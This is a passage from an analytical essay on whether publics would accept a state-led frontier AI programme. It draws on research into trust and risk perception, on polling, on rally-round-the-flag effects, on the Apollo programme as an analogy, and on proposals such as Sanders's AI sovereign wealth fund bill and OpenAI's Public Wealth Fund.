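The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist worked out how such reliance could lead to acceptance of gene technology in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In his model, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology see more benefit in it and less risk. The benefit they see makes them more willing to accept it, and the risk they see makes them less willing. Trust therefore affects acceptance indirectly, along two routes:

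effect of trust on acceptance = (T<sub>B</sub> × B) + (T<sub>R</sub> × R)

T<sub>B</sub> is the change in perceived benefit for each extra point of trust, and B is the change in acceptance for each extra point of perceived benefit. T<sub>R</sub> and R are the same quantities for risk. Both are negative, because trust lowers perceived risk and perceived risk lowers acceptance, so their product is positive. With invented values of 0.5 for T<sub>B</sub>, 0.6 for B, −0.4 for T<sub>R</sub> and −0.3 for R, an extra point of trust raises acceptance by 0.30 through benefit and 0.12 through risk, or 0.42 in all. If trust lowered perceived risk but did not raise perceived benefit, acceptance would rise by only 0.12.

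Siegrist tested the model on answers from 1,001 Swiss citizens using structural equation modelling, which estimates all the links together and checks how well they reproduce the pattern of answers. The model fitted very well. But women in the sample trusted the institutions more than men did, saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less. Evidently, more trust does not guarantee more acceptance if people see little benefit in the technology.

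Koralesky, Sirovica and colleagues (2023), in *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology*, ran three surveys of Americans and Canadians about genetically engineered farm animals, each with more than a thousand usable responses. Siegrist's model fitted again, and perceived benefit had the greatest effect on acceptance. In one survey, respondents read a proposal to edit the genes of cattle so that they could tolerate heat, and were told at random that it came from one of fifteen groups, ranging from government scientists to grocery stores. The group named had little or no effect on acceptance. Changing a single phrase in a short text is a weak test, but the result gives governments reason to doubt that putting a trusted institution's name on an AI programme will make people accept it.

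Trust also matters more for some technologies than for others. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities in charge. When the students knew little about a technology or activity, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit. When they knew a lot about it, trust had no significant connection with either.

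This evidence suggests that people rely on trust more when judging frontier AI than when judging everyday products. In June 2026, 18% of voters told Fox News that they used AI every day, and 32% said they never did. Daily use gives people some basis for judging chatbots, but it doesn't help them judge whether a company's next training run could produce a dangerous model. The sample of students was small, though, and people who use AI every day may think they know more about frontier development than they do.

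A more serious difficulty is that acceptance may produce trust, rather than the reverse. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) reports that people's attitudes to the foods seemed to determine how far they trusted the sources of information. People who disliked the foods became suspicious of the motives of whoever was informing them. Two decades after his first model, Siegrist (2021) concluded in *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people, and that most of the research consists of surveys, which provide little evidence about causes. A government whose AI programme is popular among people who trust it may therefore gain little by raising trust, since some of those people may trust it on AI only because they already like AI.

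These studies also use "acceptance" to mean something close to support. Koralesky and colleagues asked whether the risks were acceptable and whether the benefits outweighed them. These questions measure approval, so the answers can't identify people who would tolerate a technology they disapproved of.

### Costs, promises and other people's share

*Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), by the American political scientist Margaret Levi, compares how citizens of six democracies responded to military conscription over roughly two centuries. Levi called their consent contingent, meaning that people comply with heavy demands when they believe that the government keeps its promises and treats them fairly, and that enough of their fellow citizens are doing their share. French-speaking Canadians resisted conscription in both world wars far more than English speakers did, which Levi attributed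 partly to their belief that the federal government had broken its promises to them.

In Siegrist's model, trust changes what people think of a technology, whereas in Levi's account people may comply with a government request they still dislike, accepting it without supporting it. AI programmes require much less of people than conscription does, but some of the burdens are easy to identify for the people who bear them. Two-thirds of voters in the June Fox News poll opposed having data centres in their area, including 43% who strongly opposed them. If Levi is right, a town would more readily accept a data centre for a state programme if its residents believed that the promised limits on noise and electricity prices would hold and that richer towns would have to take data centres too. Similarly, a developer has less reason to delay a release for a government review if its competitors can skip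 the review, as they can under a voluntary system.

In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), the American political scientist Marc Hetherington found that trust in the federal government made little difference to support for programmes that benefit nearly everybody, such as Social Security, the public pension system. It made a considerable difference to support for programmes such as welfare and foreign aid, where people paid for benefits that went to others. White Americans who distrusted the government were less willing to support programmes for black Americans. Trust hardly affected support for these programmes among black Americans, who were not being asked to give anything up.

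By the same reasoning, a veto over AI releases should need little trust, because most voters don't feel they are giving anything up. A single state project should need far more, since it would use taxes, land and electricity for years before any benefit was certain. Hetherington studied social policy, where attitudes to race strongly affected whom people were willing to help, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. But the reasoning would explain why the same public can approve of the state restraining AI development and hesitate over the state promoting it.

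### Competence and intentions

A person can believe that officials mean well and still expect them to fail. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reviews the research on trust and risk and finds that people trust those who seem to know what they are talking about, care about public safety, and be open about what they do. Scientists and doctors tend to score well on all three, while politicians and companies do worse, especially on care and honesty.

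James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, reduce the list to competence and motives, and describe a British case in which the government lost trust on both. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in 1986. For years the government said that people could not catch it from beef. On 20 March 1996, it announced that ten young people had a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that scientists could not rule out a link to infected cattle. Consumption of British beef fell by 40%. Ministers had spoken as if the science were complete, though the gaps in it in the 1980s were not their fault.

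The effect of a government's competence on public acceptance of its AI programme depends on what people think it intends to do. People who think it means well will be glad if it is good at building powerful systems, but those who expect it to use the systems to spy on them have more to fear if it is competent. Laboratory successes would therefore reassure citizens who worry about waste, but might alarm those who worry about surveillance. Legal limits on what the state may do with its models would address that alarm if people believed the state would obey them.

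### Trust in governments to regulate AI

International surveys mostly cover regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%, just below Japan and Hungary. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from the same spring, in which a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

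The averages nearly match, but the results for individual countries often do not.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | Not surveyed |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| Germany | 49% | 70% |
| Hungary | 33% | 56% |
| United States | 31% | 44% |
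| Greece | Not surveyed | 22% |

Argentina is among the more trusting countries in one survey and second from last in the other, though the surveys were too close together for opinion to have changed. In the United States, Pew did all its interviews during the two weeks of Ipsos's survey, yet the results differ by 13 points. This may be partly because Ipsos asked about the government and Pew about the country, which people can trust without liking whoever governs it. Pew also interviewed Argentines and Indians face to face, while Ipsos relies mainly on online panels, which tend to miss poorer and rural people. The surveys support the conclusion that Indonesians are trusting and that fewer than half of Americans are, but a detailed ranking of countries would be unreliable. Neither survey gives a figure for China, where people who distrust the government have reason to hide it.

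A measure of trust in regulation, however accurate, does not show whether people trust the state to build frontier AI. A regulator checks somebody else's work, while a state that builds the systems itself has to recruit scarce engineers, spend large sums well, decide what the systems are for and report its own mistakes. Someone may trust officials to catch a company's errors without trusting them to admit their own. Americans, at least, seem to make a similar distinction, since more of them chose "none of the above" than the US government when RAND asked who should operate advanced AI. Singapore's 81% is therefore good evidence of goodwill towards state direction that restrains AI development, but much weaker evidence that Singaporeans would welcome a state laboratory.

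### What happens when the president changes

Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026, a year into Trump's second term. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% because these changes partly cancelled out.

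Poushter and colleagues report that the reversal had come by March 2025, two months after Trump took office, when 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In most of the other countries they surveyed, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than other people. A survey of Zürich students by Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth suggests why. The students trusted those who shared the values that mattered to them, and students with more trust saw less risk in pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Voters who judge a government by shared values will reconsider whether to trust it after an election, even if the same civil servants go on testing the same models.

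Easton asked whether trust belongs to an institution or to the people running it, and much of the trust in Pew's data clearly belongs to the people. A ten-year AI programme would pass through at least two presidential elections, and it might lose the confidence of many of its original supporters if the presidency changed party. It might gain new supporters among the other party's voters, but they would have spent years hearing their own politicians criticise it.

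A new president can improve the government's standing with one party, but so far none has won the confidence of most Americans on AI. Majorities of both parties, including the president's own, lacked confidence in the government in both years. Fox News (2026) found in January that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in its polls since 2023. Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, only 57% were confident. CBS News (2026) found in May that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and that Republicans were divided.

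### Support without much trust

Public acceptance of a government role in AI does not seem to depend mainly on trust. In June, 81% of Americans approved of a government veto over risky AI releases, four months after 67% expressed little or no confidence in the government as a regulator. If both polls describe the same public, at least 48% of adults (81% plus 67%, minus 100%) held both opinions.

One explanation is that many of the sceptics expect the government to do too little. In a 2025 survey across the 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27% thought it would go too far. People who expect weak regulation have little confidence in the regulator's performance but good reason to want it to have more power, so this kind of low trust can coexist with strong support for state control.

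Another possible explanation is fear of the technology companies, which slightly outweighed fear of big government in the June Fox News poll. This can be consistent with Pew's finding that more people lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (67%) than in companies to develop and use it responsibly (59%), because Pew asked how well each would do its own job, while Fox News asked which was more dangerous. Someone who thinks the government ineffective and the companies dangerous might well want the government to have a veto because they see nobody better to hold it.

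Acceptance on these grounds is much more useful to a government that wants to restrain companies than to one that wants to replace them. If the state absorbed the frontier laboratories, voters could no longer compare it with a powerful private industry and would have to judge its programme on its own merits. If the state instead formed a partnership with the companies, people who distrust them may come to distrust the officials who work with them.

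Some of the government's present supporters would be especially likely to turn against it. In January, 52% of very conservative voters had confidence in the government to regulate AI, making them one of the few groups with a majority who did. In June, very conservative voters saw big government as a greater threat than big technology companies by 11 points. The subgroups are small and the two polls interviewed different people, but the most likely explanation is that these voters trust the Trump administration and remain suspicious of federal power, so they could withdraw their trust as soon as somebody else held that power.

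### How trust is lost and regained

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is far easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had shown people 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, such as that its managers kept good or poor records, and asked how each would change their trust in the management. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07, according to the reanalysis that Eiser and White describe. Falsified records were among the most damaging items. Slovic pointed out that failures tend to be definite events, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation leaves nothing to report.

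Later research suggests that trust is sturdier than this, so an AI programme might keep the public's trust after a serious accident, or regain it. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) separated news of single events from news of general policies. For nuclear power, a bad event changed trust by 1.55 points on a three-point scale and a good event by only 0.83, much as Slovic would predict. But good and bad policies had almost the same effect, at 1.69 and 1.68. When White and Eiser described the same kinds of news as coming from the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably than nuclear power, good news had the larger effect overall.

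People's existing opinions also protect trust against bad news. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

Britain's experience with biotechnology shows that trust can recover within a few years. James and Marks found that the share of Britons with confidence in the industry, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, during a run of alarming stories about genetically modified food. By 2002 it had risen to 50%, even though farmers had accidentally planted thousands of acres of unapproved genetically modified oilseed rape since 1999. Press coverage became less frequent and less hostile after 1999, which may explain much of the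 recovery. A government running an AI programme could not count on a similar decline in coverage, because people use AI themselves and the subject is likely to stay in the news.

Authorities may also lose less trust through cautious mistakes than through careless ones. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) proposes that people judge authorities on whether they can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, whether they assume danger when unsure, and whether they are open about what happened. By these standards, some people might see the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which it withdrew after 18 days, as poor judgement, while others might see it as proper caution. Keeping the model-review framework confidential is harder to defend on any of the three grounds.

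Slovic's claim holds up best for people who have not made up their minds. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 Britons about genetically modified food. Those with clear views for or against it interpreted news to fit their existing beliefs, but among those in between, bad news had more effect than good. Many Americans are in between on state control of AI, so a scandal or serious accident would probably do the most harm early in a programme. The study also identified several measures as important for keeping trust in regulators, including labels on modified products, public consultation and company liability for damage. A government could introduce equivalent measures for AI before its programme had any successes.

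## How foreign rivalry raises acceptance, and for how long

A government that people do not much trust can still win acceptance for an AI programme if they fear a foreign rival more. Suppose a ministry wants to build a large computing centre, keep its work secret and give it priority on the power grid. If it presents the centre as an industrial project, it will have to answer questions about cost, noise and whether a company could do the job better. If it persuades voters that a hostile country will use AI to overpower theirs unless the centre opens within two years, those questions will seem petty. Voters will see haste as sensible, secrecy as a way to keep spies out, and a single command as the normal way to organise defence. Anyone who still objects will have to explain why the objection doesn't help the enemy. Many people will prefer to say nothing, and their silence will count as acceptance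 even if few of them support the centre.

In the United States, politicians have often used the rivalry with China to argue against state restraint of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an "arms race frame" that has dominated debate about AI policy since 2022, in which one country's gain is the other's loss and security takes priority over regulation. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Although this rivalry can make safety reviews less acceptable, fear of a rival can also justify restraints such as export bans. Lutnick cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence when explaining the order against Anthropic, and in a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 63% of American voters, including 73% of Republicans, thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential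 adversaries.

### Rallies and how they fade

The best-studied effect of foreign danger on public opinion is the "rally round the flag", a rise in approval of a country's leader during an international crisis. The American political scientist John Mueller measured it in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). Between 1945 and January 1969, Gallup asked Americans about 300 times whether they approved of how the president was doing the job. Mueller used multiple regression to separate the effects of time in office, major international events, economic slumps and war on approval. Presidents generally lost popularity over time, but international crises interrupted the decline. Mueller counted only specific, dramatic and sharply focused events that involved the president directly, according to Murray's *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*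 (2017).

Murray reviews two explanations for rallies in public support for a president. One is patriotism. People under threat identify with their nation, and so with its leader. The other is that critics fall silent. When a crisis breaks, the president controls most of the information, and opposition politicians see little to gain by attacking. Reporters then have mainly the government's case to report, and part of the public concludes that the president is doing well. Murray finds that patriotism better explains how the biggest rallies start, while the return of criticism helps explain how they end.

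Most rallies are small. Early studies, which concentrated on famous crises, put them at 5 to 7 percentage points. When researchers used fuller lists, the average was 1.4 points across 41 crises between 1950 and 1985, and zero for American deployments that involved no combat. Only full-scale wars and attacks as shocking as those of 11 September 2001 consistently produce large rallies. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, analysed 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries and concluded that 46 military disputes had, on average, lowered approval of national leaders. A war does not guarantee a rally either. Cassier (2026), in *The myth of rally round the flag*, reports that nearly three months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a majority of Americans disapproved of how Trump had handled the conflict.

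Even large rallies fade. According to *Rally 'round the flag effect*, approval of President George W. Bush rose from about 51% to 90% within two weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but more than half of that gain was gone by November 2002, when his approval was 68%. President Barack Obama gained 6 points when American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, and lost them all by the end of June. According to adambrown.info's *Kernell*, the political scientist Samuel Kernell treated a rally as weakening over five months and then disappearing.

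Competition over AI has few of the features Mueller required for a rally. It goes on for years, and most of it happens in laboratories and data centres that voters never see. A foreign attack using AI would fit his criteria much better, and Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans think one is at least somewhat likely within two decades. The rally after such an attack might be enough to launch a state project, but the project would probably need money and electricity long after the rally ended.

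A Chinese breakthrough might not rally the American public at all. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its AI model in January 2025, many Americans installed its app, which RAND notes became the most downloaded in both Apple's and Google's app stores.

### What Americans would give up to stay ahead

Outside a crisis, rivalry with China is a background worry for Americans, who differ over how much it matters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. The share calling it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30, and 54% among Republicans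 and 34% among Democrats. A government that used the race to justify an AI programme would therefore appeal most to older people and Republicans, and least to young adults, who would live with the results longest.

Believing that the country is behind does not seem to create urgency by itself. In the same survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Women were more likely than men to put China ahead (41% to 31%), and Democrats more likely than Republicans (43% to 30%). Yet women and Democrats considered American leadership less important than men and Republicans did.

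RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. This suggests that the worry comes from people's view of China rather than their knowledge of the technology. If so, better relations with China could weaken the case for an American programme even if Chinese AI kept improving.

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79% of people in a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit organisation, thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's figure rises to 77% when it includes people who answered "somewhat important", so Gallup's majority probably contains many lukewarm supporters. The 80% who would keep safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly came from the same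 Gallup survey, so at least 59% of Americans (79% plus 80%, minus 100%) wanted both the lead and the rules.

Gallup's question about rules did not mention losing to China, but other pollsters have asked about that directly. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that the threat of China taking the lead can weaken support for restrictions, though even then only a minority favoured rapid development.

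Rivalry had a much larger effect on opinions about weapons. In its 2025 survey, Gallup asked 3,128 adults, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), about developing autonomous weapons that use AI. At first 39% were in favour and 48% were against. When asked to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Gallup put both questions to the same people instead of to separate random groups, so some may have changed their answer because the second question seemed to invite it. Still, a 14-point rise is large, and nearly all of it must have come from former opponents, since the undecided share hardly moved.

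A rival's weapon is a danger, and building one's own is an obvious response. It is harder to see a rival's lead in chatbots or drug discovery as a danger, or weaker safety rules at home as a defence against it. Appeals to rivalry also do badly against drawbacks that people can see. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested the argument that more data centres would bring jobs and keep the country competitive with China. A reply that construction should go ahead only with protection for consumers and the environment beat it by 44 points, while a reply that construction should slow or stop beat it by only 4. People evidently found the argument somewhat persuasive but wanted conditions attached.

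None of these polls asked whether the government should own or command AI development in order to win. The nearest evidence is the regression by Sargent and colleagues, which found that people more concerned about China were more likely to name the US government, rather than "none of the above", as the body they would trust to operate advanced AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Free Trade Exceptions* reports that Americans support protectionist measures more when the aim is to constrain a great-power rival. Rivalry probably does make some people more willing to let the state direct an industry, but the size of this effect for AI is unknown.

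### Experiments with a foreign threat

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on 2,000 American adults to test whether fear of a rival changes opinions or merely accompanies them, which polls can't show. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three randomly assigned news articles. The first quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

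The nationalist article had no measurable effect on support for military investment or for cooperation. Neither did the Hawking article, but the Musk article reduced support for military investment. Respondents also saw little conflict between the two policies, as agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05).

This is weaker evidence against the power of rivalry than it appears, because even the people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore tested whether a patriotic argument adds anything once people have heard of the race, not whether hearing of the race affects them. A better design would leave China out of one version and ask about a specific state programme.

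Experiments outside AI suggest that a Chinese threat does not overcome party loyalty. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* tested messages about the threat and found no significant reduction in any of four measures of hostility between the parties. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) argues that citizens may judge a foreign threat by what their party says about it, and may accept the erosion of civil liberties if their party calls for it. Since Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI already depends on who is president, an appeal to rivalry may mostly raise acceptance among the president's voters.

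The experimental evidence from China is about AI products rather than state programmes. Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts* (2026) tests whether the same nationalist feeling can turn people against foreign AI and towards their own. Cheng first analysed social media discussion of a domestic hardware company under foreign sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. People carried stories of victimhood from the sanctions into their judgements of the foreign system, but discussed the domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. In a survey experiment, signals of a foreign technological threat significantly reduced positive feelings towards the foreign system. In a third study, Cheng described an identical model to different people as the work of their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that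 people judge AI by the country it represents as well as by what it can do.

There is better evidence that threat messages cause hostility to foreign AI than that they cause enthusiasm for domestic AI, because the evidence of enthusiasm is pride expressed in online discussion, which the Chinese authorities censor. Someone can also be proud of a Chinese model without thinking that the state should control the company that built it.

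### The race to the Moon

The Apollo programme is the best historical test of rivalry as a reason for a large civilian technology project. The United States undertook it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, at great public expense, and pollsters tracked opinion throughout. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) collected the polls to test the common belief that Americans had been enthusiastic. He found that for nearly all of the 1960s, most Americans doubted that Apollo was worth its cost. Between 45% and 60% consistently said that the government was spending too much on space.

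The questions varied, so the figures below do not form a single trend. The 1961 result comes from Pessimists Archive's *The Moon Landing was Opposed by Majority of US*, and its question wording comes from the National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014). The 1967 results come from SpaceRef's *Poll*, the 1970 result from New Space Economy (2025), and the others from Launius.

| Date | Question | Result |
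|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Spend an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 a person, on sending a man to the Moon? | 33% in favour |
| Summer 1965 | Cut or increase the space budget? | About 33% for a cut, 16% for an increase |
| October 1965 | Should the government fund human trips to the Moon? | Just over half in favour |
| July 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | 34% yes, 54% no |
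| July 1969 | Is Apollo worth its cost? | 53% yes |
| 1970 | Is the money spent on space worth the benefits? | 56% no |

While Apollo was running, the share of Americans who thought it was worth the money exceeded half only once, reaching 53% in the month of the first landing. Even in 1965, when a majority briefly favoured going to the Moon, 57% told the Harris poll they would rather spend the money on desalinating seawater, according to HuffPost.

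Scientific American recounts that NASA, the American space agency, received $5.1 billion for 1964 and $5.3 billion for 1965, although Congress was becoming uneasy. Its share of federal spending peaked in the mid-1960s, some years before the moon landing, then dropped back to around 1%, where it has mostly stayed. Funding therefore began to shrink while the race with the Soviet Union was still on. Launius quotes *Newsweek*'s explanation at the time, that the Vietnam War and the condition of the poor had made spaceflight look like a national self-indulgence.

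### Agreement among leaders

Apollo survived for ten years because political leaders agreed on it and the public accepted it without strongly supporting it. In a recorded meeting on 21 November 1962, President John F. Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that getting to the Moon before the Russians should be the agency's top priority. Kennedy said the cost was wrecking the budget and only the race could justify it, "because I am not that interested in space". Launius argues that a space programme needs active agreement among leaders but only acquiescence from the public.

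Rivalry may not fully explain why the leaders persisted with Apollo. According to slides published by the National Academies, Kennedy had looked for ways out of the commitment, and the program became critical to his legacy after 1963, the year he was assassinated. From then on, cancelling it would have meant abandoning a dead president's promise as well as losing to the Soviet Union.

Leaders of both American parties now describe AI as a contest with China. Trump speaks of a race for global dominance, and Joe Biden stressed keeping the technology from adversaries. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, fear of losing took hold in Washington after China published its national AI plan in 2017, and some of those who promote the idea of a race want government contracts or looser regulation. Voters have accepted the goal of leading but not the demand for fewer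 rules. If Apollo is a guide, a state AI programme could survive voters' lack of enthusiasm as long as prominent politicians in both parties did not attack it. Research on rallies in public support suggests the same, since they tend to fade when criticism returns.

Apollo is a limited comparison because it was easy to ignore. It cost a great deal of public money, but it did not threaten anyone's job or privacy, and few people could have thought its success would harm them. Frontier AI gives people many more reasons to resist, so leaders would find it harder to prevent public opposition, even if they agreed among themselves.

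*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that a national AI programme should follow Apollo's open, civilian model because a secret military project would feed suspicion. Openness may well have spared Apollo that suspicion, but it did not convince most Americans that the programme was worth its cost. An AI programme that needed their enthusiasm would need more than openness to win it.

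### When the race is won, lost or doubted

Winning the race to the Moon did little to secure Apollo's funding. Within about a year of the landing, a majority again thought the benefits of space spending were not worth the money, and the last mission flew in December 1972. By Kennedy's reasoning this made sense, since the only justification for the expense was beating the Soviet Union, which the landing had done.

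NASA kept the public's goodwill. In polls from 1978 to 1999, more than 70% of Americans had a favourable impression of the space programme, and since the 1980s majorities have said that the Moon landing was worth it. Yet most thought the government could spend the money better elsewhere, and more people opposed sending astronauts to Mars than supported it. Rivalry had made Apollo acceptable for long enough to finish it, while its success gave NASA something closer to Easton's diffuse support. That support protected the agency's reputation but did not secure funding for another programme like Apollo.

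An AI race has no clear endpoint like the Moon landing. A government could therefore keep saying that the race was undecided, and public acceptance might last longer than it did for Apollo. But the government would also have no clear victory to turn into lasting goodwill.

There is less evidence about how people react when they think their country is losing. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% of Americans are confident that their country will have the most advanced AI in a decade, whereas nearly half thought in 1965 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. The comparison is loose because the AI question was about the future and the space question was about the present. Pessimism could make people demand a greater effort, or persuade them that the effort is a waste of money. Pew's survey gives some reason to expect the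 second reaction, since women and Democrats were more likely to see China ahead but less likely to care.

People may also stop believing in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously speaking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It adds that China may feel forced to race if the story of a race takes hold. A government that had used the race to justify an AI programme would then have reason to keep telling that story, because its own project would depend on it and China's response would seem to confirm it. Negotiating a slowdown with China would also be awkward for that government, because a successful agreement would remove its main argument for haste and secrecy.

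## Plans to share the gains of AI with the public

Rivalry may persuade people to accept the costs of an AI programme, but it gives them nothing in return. Some politicians and AI companies now propose to make every citizen a part-owner of the industry. Most of their plans use a public wealth fund, a state-run investment fund that holds assets on behalf of citizens and may pay them dividends. The plans differ in how the fund would get its shares, who would vote those shares, and how any money would reach households.

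### Half the stock by law

The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

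The company would then pay a tax in newly issued shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would halve. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also owe the fund a new share for every share it later sold to investors or gave to employees.

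A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would take control. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress, subject to Senate approval, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each board as those shares allowed. In a speech in the Congressional Record, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders said this would let the government block decisions that hurt the public. With half the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need some private shareholders' support to pass one.

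The bill would allow Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass further laws to do so. It could send people cash or spend the money on health care, education or housing.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from, because the bill says payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan relies on a 5% dividend from the AI companies, which would be $350 billion a year on the $7 trillion fund Sanders expects. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in all. Chipmakers can afford dividends, but several AI developers are losing money. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The commission could choose to sell shares instead, but each sale would reduce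 its votes and future income.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January, when Sanders will have to introduce the bill again. Their Senate majority will be 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

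OpenAI proposed its own Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. The company wants the fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, as Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would hold a broad mix of long-term investments in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not say who would pay for its proposed fund, run it or vote its shares. It says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to start the fund. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so it would be unfair to judge them as draft legislation, but citizens cannot yet tell what they would receive.

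Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested a source of money. Gardels reports that Altman proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies paid in new shares and the fund never sold any, its part of each company after n years would be:

fund's share = 1 − 0.975<sup>n</sup>

The fund would own 2.5% after one year, about 22% after ten, and more than half after 28. Altman's tax would therefore end up close to Sanders's, but only after a generation. Investors would have time to adjust, but the fund would hold very little for people who lost their jobs in the first few years.

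### A voluntary stake

In *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Nolan (2026) reports that companies would donate shares under the plan being discussed with the Trump administration, and that people in the industry expected stakes of 1% to 5%. On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which would become a partner in the AI revolution. Altman had been suggesting the idea to officials since early 2025.

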